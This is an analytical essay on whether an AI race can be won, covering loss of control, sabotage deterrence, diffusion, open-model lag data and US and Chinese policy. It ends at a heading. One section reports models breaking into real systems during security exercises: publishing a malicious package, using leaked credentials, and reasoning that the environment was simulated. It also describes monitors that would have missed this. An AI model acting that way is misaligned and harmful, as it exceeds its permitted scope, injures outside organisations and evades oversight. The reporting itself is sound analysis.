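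Supporters of racing say that researchers need powerful systems to learn how to control them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI that a developer could handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. Tests measure the gap between the two. When they find no gap left, the developer has to stop, which a developer in a race cannot risk. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests, so a race would make that research far less useful. Racing also gives researchers less time to learn from each generation of models, half as much if development runs twice as fast. AI assistants could make up some of the lost time, but a company afraid of its rival would probably put most of them to work on the next model.

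### Break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises built by an outside firm. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access and had to find a hidden piece of information, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

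The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. To upload software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python programs, the model needed an email address to open an account. It looked for ways to buy a phone number, including payment credentials and cryptocurrency, and when that failed it found a free disposable email service. It then published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

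Throughout the incident, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. To check this, Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding history recognised a real system much more readily. The researchers concluded that the model tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

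When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, it considered them closer to operational failures than to faults in its models. By September it had changed its view and acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One new type of monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Another type, which blocks harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

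The same assessment contains evidence for the other side. None of the models tried to hide what it had done, worked with another model or pursued a goal beyond its exercise. One stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. When researchers recreated part of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The lower rate in the newer models gives some support to the idea that developers learn to control AI by building it.

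Similar incidents happened outside Anthropic. In July an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

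These incidents show that a company can badly misjudge its own models, and Anthropic did not discover until August what one of them had done in January. People could presumably have stopped the models if they had been watching, so this was not a full loss of control. The incidents are also weak evidence about the effects of haste. Anthropic traced the internet access to a mistake and could not find a single cause in training for the bad reasoning, though it cites the incidents as one reason to slow down.

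### Attack and sabotage

A state can fear a rival that is ahead in AI without believing that the rival will lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if the leader loses control of its AI, every state is at risk, and if the leader keeps control, it can dominate the others. A frightened state could secretly corrupt the leader's training runs, attack its computers or, in the last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that such sabotage is already easy enough to deter any state from making an open bid for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

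Nuclear retaliation punishes an attacker afterwards, while sabotage would stop an AI project before it succeeded, so nobody would win the race. To keep it that way, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to state in advance how they would escalate and to place data centres far from cities. Everyone would lose only if the sabotage grew into a war. If it stayed limited, the result would be a stalemate that might suit everyone.

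Katzke and Futerman think that it could. In their view, superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if it could cancel a rival's second strike, so China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. Either might decide that a limited strike on data centres and chip factories was less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to race without this danger, and reject them all:

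- Its rivals might not realise what is at stake, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to hurry.
- It might hide the project, but the energy, supply chains and staff involved would probably give it away.
- Its rivals might expect to win, but that implies a very close race with no time to spare for safety.

Spying does not remove the danger of an AI race. If rivals can steal the leader's work, the lead disappears, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

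Other researchers doubt that sabotage could hold a race back for long. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train advanced AI without enormous data centres, leaving saboteurs no obvious target. Before then, better security could rule out secret sabotage and leave missiles as the only threat.

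It is also unclear whether a government would go that far. Rendall and colleagues think many politicians will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might do the same if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. A crisis could also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

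Nuclear history gives mixed support to the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened. The Soviet Union used its spies inside the Manhattan Project to copy the bomb, though it was then an American ally and had no reason yet to sabotage the project. For AI, Katzke and Futerman have to rely on a war game, in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

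Governments could also go to war because they misjudged who was ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each think it was stronger than the other. One of them might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

### Power at home

Katzke and Futerman's remaining argument is close to Amodei's warning about a seizure of power inside a democracy. A company's managers, the head of a government project or a group of security officials might use AI to take control of their own country. A race makes this danger worse because the project has to be fast and secret, so legislators and the public get no chance to decide how to govern it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any constitution could restrain so much power. If they are right, Americans who won the race could hope for a benevolent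 despot at best, and would have lost the democracy they raced to protect.

This is the weakest of the three arguments that nobody wins, because the few people who ended up in control might well think they had won. The argument would also mean less to the Chinese Communist Party, which already rules without competitive elections and might worry only about the wrong official or company getting hold of the system. Rules about who may give orders to AI, like those Amodei has proposed, could in principle deal with the problem without ending the race.

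### What each argument needs

| Argument | What has to be true | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI becomes powerful enough to overwhelm its makers, and racing developers cannot stop when tests go badly | Safety research that keeps pace, or a lead that its holder uses to slow down |
| Attack or sabotage | A rival believes that it will be dominated or endangered, can see how close the leader is, and can reach the project | Secrecy, strong defences, or fear of nuclear retaliation |
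| Concentrated power | The winner does control its AI, and a small group directs it | Laws and institutions that still bind that group |

Loss of control and concentrated power cannot both fully happen, since in one case nobody controls the AI and in the other a few people do. This makes the overall view harder to refute because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, evidence that AI will stay under control could be a reason to think misuse more likely. But all three arguments depend on AI becoming, or seeming about to become, enormously powerful. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI spreads gradually through the world's economies, as Industrial Revolution technologies did, other states could probably keep up with the leader, and their argument would not apply.

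The view that everyone loses must also hold for a state that races alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum account for the risks by cutting each side's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. A state that holds back while its rival races still gets 0, so it would do better to race. They also cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The payoff for joint restraint is also 3, so a state that trusted its rival to hold back would neither gain nor lose by racing. With these payoffs, racing is never the worse choice. Everyone loses only if racing alone is worse than joint restraint. Loss of control could make it worse, since an AI that escapes its makers would endanger them even if their rivals had stopped.

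### Who wants to slow down

The letter that Carroll signed, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,224 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signers saw "a real risk" that AI's abilities would soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and noted that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for setting the pace of automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. By one count that evening, the signers were about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff.

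They did not all share Carroll's view, and The Decoder noted that their published comments differed widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. From outside, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the letter was too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or more than 90. The letter shows that many people who build AI fear loss of control, but only a few of them wrote that nobody could win.

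In June Anthropic had argued for building the means to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI development. It expected to join a pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called this "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Anthropic thought a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less, because it would mainly change who was in front.

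The tone sharpened in September. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework. Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic to avoid contributing to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, publicly confirmed part of Coxon's account, according to Fortune (2026). Unlike Coxon, most of the people who signed the letter are presumably still building AI.

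### Waiting for proof

Two bombed cities and hundreds of tests showed what nuclear weapons do. By 1985 military planners could count each other's missiles and estimate how many would survive a first strike. Nobody had seen a war between two nuclear powers, and nuclear winter had only been calculated, but most of the reasoning started from measured effects. When Soviet staff officers privately concluded in 1968 that troops could not advance quickly across a nuclear battlefield, they knew what radiation does to soldiers.

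Nobody has observed loss of control on a catastrophic scale. Predicting the ruin of every competitor from the break-ins of 2026 means assuming that models will become far more capable, that their faults will persist and that people will not notice in time. Experts therefore disagree widely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

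People who fear an AI race reply that waiting for such proof defeats the purpose. The rest of the world survived Hiroshima and could learn from it, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that there may be only one chance with superintelligence, because people who have lost control cannot go back to a safer version. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that there can be no decisive evidence about how hard such systems are to control until someone has built them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, compared relying on the danger never arriving to driving towards a cliff and expecting to run out of fuel first.

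Nuclear scientists faced the same problem before the first atomic test in 1945. Some of them feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they could not find out by trying. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the test went ahead because calculations put the risk lower. AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating the risk of losing control, so they cannot show that it is anywhere near as small. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments would accept a risk of more than 10 per cent to avoid falling behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

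Compton's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, which is a strong reason for caution but a weaker reason to declare that an AI race cannot be won. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people, by hypothesis, cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. That is true, but being hard to imagine does not make a threat probable either. A government could honestly say today that nobody knows how to win an AI race safely, but to say that nobody can win one, it would have to know how hard superintelligence is to control.

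## The view that AI competition has no finish line

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked who had won the race for electricity, cars or computers. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates got rich, and electricity changed every rich country, but the balance of power between countries hardly moved. All developed countries now have all three technologies. If AI is like these, nobody can win the race for it once and for all, and a government could say so without knowing how hard superintelligence is to control.

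Critics have made this objection to the race metaphor since at least 2019, when Pascal and Hwang asked in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* what the United States and China were supposed to be racing toward. They described machine learning as a toolbox, with uses from recognising objects in pictures to composing symphonies, and could not see what it would mean for a whole country to be "better" at it. They still wanted the United States to lead, but distinguished leading from winning.

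The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan compared the AI race to the space race. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, reply that the space race ended when someone planted a flag on the Moon, and that AI competition has no such endpoint. In their view, a country could permanently win a military AI race only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or frightening it into permanent submission. They think politicians who want such a victory should say so openly.

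### Why a technology takes longer to spread than to invent

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning that almost every industry can use it but gets the full benefit only after reorganising around it. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the idea to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

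Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into products. People and firms then adopt the products and learn to use them. Finally, organisations, professions and laws change to suit the products. Each stage has its own speed limits, and they expect the economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of keeping it are plain. On this account, if a country's laboratories are months ahead in the first stage, a rival could match most of what that country has gained long before the last stage is over.

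Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, reached a similar view through economic history. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he credits Britain's industrial lead to iron machinery rather than to cotton mills, the usual explanation. Iron machinery spread slowly through the whole British economy, and more widely than in France or the Netherlands.

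Ding told the South China Morning Post, in an interview reposted in *China vs. USA* (2026), that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades would decide which country comes out ahead. Under his theory, countries still have a great deal to compete for, but they would not win it by being first to build a new model.

### Claims that 2026 has put under strain

Pascal and Hwang wrote that AI "is not a strategic weapon" and that for the foreseeable future it would probably improve existing weapons only a little at a time. This is no longer true of hacking, which needs no new factories and no cooperation from the victim. In a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, the AI model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users.

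In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, so nobody had to "fret as much about the speed of capability development". But the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was an internal OpenAI model.

They also wrote that the AI community was "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself, and that 2027 would look pretty much like 2025. The first claim is hard to maintain now that AI is, by METR's estimate, speeding up Anthropic's research. Their position has moved since. Narayanan, in a July lecture published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), defended the framework "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, such as one caused by self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in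 *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) and put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on its agenda.

They have some evidence for their remaining doubts. AI has improved quickly on tasks whose results are easy to check, but expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced when they tried open-ended research. The two findings are compatible because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. But AI can speed up research without doing all of it, for example by writing the code and running the experiments while people choose the questions.

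The argument that AI will spread slowly is also weakest in AI research, where the inventors use the technology themselves and have no outside customer or regulator to persuade. Narayanan acknowledged in July that his own field was the first to face the question of how to adapt. Hospitals and courts may well take decades to absorb AI, as he expects, but a laboratory can use its latest model to build the next one without waiting for them.

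### How long leads last

The best public data compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through a service the developer controls. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) put both kinds on a common index of test scores. For each open model, he counted back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

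The lags on the day of release, in order of release, show no steady trend:

| Open model | Developer | Days behind on release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

Other measurements mostly give longer lags. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the hacking scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap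 of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models, deliberately or not, to the public tests.

The choice of test can greatly change how far behind a model appears. By Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. In SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, which averages four tests, the same model finally overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more than a year old.

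These figures are also an imperfect measure of China's lag behind the United States. The real gap would be shorter if Chinese companies have closed models better than their open ones, and longer if American laboratories have unreleased models better than their public ones. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. Still, a gap of months is far shorter than the decades for which a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft.

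### How followers catch up

In distillation, a trailing developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is cheap because the leading developer has already paid to find out how to produce good answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

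Some people concluded that distillation explained all of China's progress. American companies strengthened their defences against it in 2026, and from late July until Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, Chinese laboratories released only fast, cheap models and no flagships. The Chinese columnist She Zongming, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), called K3.1 Pro the plainest counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. The release suggests that Moonshot has methods of its own, though it could also have trained the model on answers collected before the defences went up.

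Published research lets competitors catch up without deceit. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. A secret method can also help rivals once its results are public. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but said little about how it had built it. The release showed competitors that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

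Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. Knowing which ideas failed, for example, can save the new employer months of experiments. Governments can also steal information they cannot get by hiring, and Arbel and Tokson think that AI companies' networks are much easier targets than the classified buildings that hold nuclear secrets.

Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last. Only a few organisations can build stealth aircraft or the machines that print the most advanced chips, because the work takes huge investment, industrial capacity and skills that nobody can fully write down. Arbel and Tokson expect AI to spread faster because so much of it consists of ideas and software.

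### Whether short gaps would stay short

All of these measurements come from a period in which people did most of the research. If AI made research ten times as fast, a 93-day lag would equal about two and a half years of progress at the old pace, though Raschka's number would not change.

The gap in days could grow as well, because most ways of catching up depend on what the leader chooses to release. A follower cannot send questions to a model that its developer uses only in-house, and may not learn that a new method has worked. Hiring and spying would still be possible. A faster pace would also favour whoever has the most computing power. By Epoch AI's count, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China.

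Arbel and Tokson say that self-improving AI would bring a durable lead only if growth became exponential. They doubt it would, because technologies usually give diminishing returns and because hardware and electricity would eventually hold research back. Without exponential growth, they expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves.

They set too strict a condition, since a research speed-up that lasted without growing would keep a follower years of progress behind until the gains levelled off. They are right that diminishing returns would then close the gap, and Toby Ord's modelling also has progress levelling off. But if hardware becomes the main limit, the contest shifts from ideas, which leak, to chip factories and data centres, where by their own account leads have lasted for decades. China's strength in power generation might offset this. Evidence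 on today's gaps cannot settle whether a lead would last, because it shows how fast followers copy finished models, not how fast they could match a laboratory whose AI was doing the research.

Alexander had written that being two years behind normally means having slightly worse AI, just as a country without stealth bombers still has bombers. He thought a race would have a winner only if AI crossed a threshold and then improved itself extremely fast, and that whoever got there first would probably lose control of the result. He doubted then that this would happen, but he later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which it does, and he now disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about self-improvement. They reply that better technical design cannot remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. That is a good reason to expect slow economic growth, but it is less reassuring about hacking,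 where many of those obstacles do not apply.

### Endless or ruinous

"A nuclear war cannot be won" means that such a war would ruin everyone who fought it. "Nobody can win at AI" could mean the same thing, and does to people who fear loss of control. To those who compare AI to electricity, it means that the competition never ends. Every country continues to trade even though nobody wins at trade in that sense.

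Endless competition gives nobody a reason to stop. Arbel and Tokson consider an American lead in AI "worth having", and deny only that it justifies abandoning ordinary regulation. A president who agreed with them could declare the race unwinnable and still build every planned data centre. Chinese leaders could sign such a declaration just as easily because, as Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policy aims to put AI to use, not to reach AGI. A declaration that the race would ruin both countries would be much harder to sign, because legislators and voters would ask why either government was still funding it.

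The weaker declaration could still do some good if governments believed it, because a government that sees no finish line has less reason to cut short a safety test or attack a rival that seems about to win. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race helps to create one, because each side takes the other's investment as a threat and invests more in return. They think that without such talk, governments could consider shared safety standards, agreements on military AI and a more measured pace. Believing that there is no finish line would remove an objection to these measures, but it would not oblige anyone to adopt them.

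Some of the people who hold this view most firmly do not want a halt. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slower change can buy time, but criticise those who treat slower progress in AI as the main way to keep society safe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to spread defences across society, because keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint. They could agree that an AI race "cannot be won" but would have no reason to add that it "must never be run". In the Reagan–Gorbachev formula, "must never be fought" follows from "cannot be won" because "cannot be won" means that a nuclear war would be ruinous.

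Two governments could also sign the same words and mean different things, since one might think it was acknowledging a shared danger and the other that it was commenting on economics. Arbel and Tokson see ordinary AI as an endless competition, but call building superintelligence before anyone can align it with human interests "a race toward a brick wall". On their view, governments could truthfully declare only that competition over AI in general has no end. If they confined the declaration to superintelligence, they could say that everyone would lose, which would give them a reason to stop.

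## What the American and Chinese governments appear to believe

A declaration that nobody can win an AI race would mean little if one of its signers expected to win. Outsiders have to infer what a government believes from evidence of varying quality. Speeches are easy to make and tailored to their audience. Strategy documents give ministries instructions and sometimes targets, which outsiders can check later. Spending and export controls are better evidence, because a government seldom keeps paying for a policy it does not believe in, though the same policy can fit several beliefs. American analysts had the same problem in 1980 with the Soviet Union, whose politicians called it madness to count on victory in a nuclear war while its officers wrote about how to win one.

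### Washington's two ideas of winning

On 23 July 2025 Donald Trump published a strategy titled *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* and told the launch audience that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. The administration opens the plan by describing a race for "global dominance". It says the country with the largest AI ecosystem, meaning the chips, models and applications that others buy and build on, will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country can lose that kind of lead within a few years, as a company can lose market share. Most of the plan's measures, such as lighter regulation, quicker permits for data centres and a programme to export American AI to allies, suit a long contest for customers. The plan also recommends stricter enforcement of chip controls and more research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

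Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles the AI talks with China, has described a lead in AI as something closer to a decisive advantage. In June 2026 he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He added that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if Beijing came out on top.

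The occasion explains some of this. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) notes that Trump has given similar warnings, aimed largely at people who want to restrict data centres or slow AI down. State legislators were introducing limits on data centres at a record pace. Warning that China might win helps in that argument, whether or not the speaker thinks the race has an end. On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US–China Relations, which promotes contact between the two countries. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he talked about shared risks and about "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

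On 19 November, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen that AI, which he now calls "super intelligence" or SI, was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that governments had to manage very carefully. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him, from White House press pool reports, as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". The Turkish report, Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says instead that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The two words sound alike, but someone who opposes "globalist" regulation might still accept strict American rules, while someone who opposes "robust" regulation would not. On either reading, Trump rejected binding international limits on AI and said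 that the United States would not let them happen.

He announced no new policy in the speech, and leaders' speeches at APEC are not binding. Still, it was consistent with what he said in September, on the day he accepted an alert system with China. He said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, summarizes his view as that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China.

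### What the chip controls imply

Three days before Trump's speech, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been getting around the ban on buying the best chips by renting computing power from data centres abroad. The new rules also restrict several countries from giving Chinese firms remote access, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

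Export controls are stronger evidence of what Washington believes than speeches are, because they cost American companies sales. A government that thought of AI as it thinks of electricity would have little reason to accept those losses. The controls make sense if being ahead of China is worth a great deal, and presidents of both parties have kept them.

But Washington also lets China buy American chips. Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, Bessent told the television channel CNBC on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the H200 a second-tier chip. These sales are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. An official who expected the race to end within two or three years, with the winner dominating the loser, would be unlikely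 to allow them. Defenders of the sales argue that Chinese companies have less reason to build their own chips if they depend on American ones. That argument fits the action plan's idea of winning, which is for the world to run on American technology.

American officials also disagree among themselves. In the same interview, Bessent played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, saying that everyone was committed to carrying out Trump's instructions. The policy could therefore change a lot if different advisers gained influence over Trump, even if the evidence about AI stayed the same.

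Spending on AI is weak evidence of what the American government believes, because private companies supply most of the money. Trump announced the Stargate project at the White House in January 2025, with plans for up to $500 billion of data centres, but OpenAI and its partners were to pay for it. Their investors could earn a good return even if AI never gave any country a decisive advantage.

### What Beijing has said and planned

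China's main AI policy is the "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out in detail in August 2025. Its targets are for how widely AI is used, with more than 70 per cent of people and organisations using AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet these targets with models several months behind America's best. The policy also lists six areas in which to apply AI, starting with scientific research and including industry, public services and government.

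An older State Council document, from 2017, is more competitive. It set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It predates large language models, and it treats leadership much as the American action plan does, as a matter of industry and standards.

Xi Jinping has both promoted AI and warned about it. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and official reports of the session stressed self-reliance and practical use. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said at the Washington summit in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, and that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Xi repeated his call for human control in Shenzhen in November, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*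 (2026). In his message to the APEC leaders there, he called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged member countries to use AI to upgrade their industries.

To a Chinese official, human control of AI can mean both preventing AI systems from escaping their makers and letting the Party decide what those systems say and do. A leader who worried only about censorship could therefore also call for human control.

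In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

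The Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, which makes the essay better evidence of its views than a remark to foreign journalists. But the essay is about global governance, a subject on which Beijing wants other countries to accept its proposals, and it does not commit any ministry to anything. It matters because Chinese officials can now cite a Party journal when they argue that AI endangers everyone. A threat to human survival would threaten China however far ahead it was, which comes close to saying that nobody can win. The official accounts of Xi and his ministers' 2026 meetings with Trump do not record them saying so.

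### Whether China is racing for AGI

Chan and Ding both think that Chinese policy is mainly about putting AI to use. AI Plus supports their view, and so does the timescale of government funding. In March 2025 China's planning agency announced a fund to attract about a trillion yuan ($138 billion) for AI and other advanced technologies over twenty years. A government that expected the race to end by 2030 would want the money sooner.

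Chinese purchases of chips also suggest that Beijing is not in a sprint. Bessent mentioned "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as the Chinese try to build their own industry, in which he thought they were "probably many years behind". A government in a sprint would buy every chip it could, but Beijing seems willing to accept less computing power now to depend less on the United States later. However, Bessent had a reason to make the licensed sales sound harmless. Chinese companies had also been renting better chips abroad at the same time, so they had not given up on American hardware.

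Chinese companies also give away their best models, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government that believed AI could give it a decisive advantage would presumably have stopped the company.

Other analysts think China is racing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took this view when it recommended an American AGI programme in 2024, and one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University made a more careful case in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025). They found that many Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone will lead to general intelligence, and that the state supports other routes, including systems modelled on the brain. If they are right, someone looking only for a Chinese copy of OpenAI could miss China's programme.

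Some Chinese companies state the goal openly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company aims to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that the final aim was superintelligence. The Chinese government has more power over Alibaba than the American government has over Google, and it does not need its own laboratory if it can direct private ones.

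Some of this disagreement is about what counts as racing. A country that funds research on AGI is competing, but it is racing only if it also gives up caution, and the evidence from AI Plus, chip orders and open models does not show whether Chinese laboratories do that. I find Chan and Ding more convincing about the state's policy up to 2026, because Beijing has refused chips and allowed its best models to leave the country, and those sacrifices are hard to explain if it expects a finish line. The commission's view would look much stronger if Beijing moved most of its scarce chips to one project and told companies to stop publishing their models.

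The *Qiushi* essay could be an early sign of such a change. Anyone who fears an intelligence explosion must believe that one is possible, and a government that comes to believe this may decide either to prevent the explosion or to be the one that controls it.

### What the two governments have told each other

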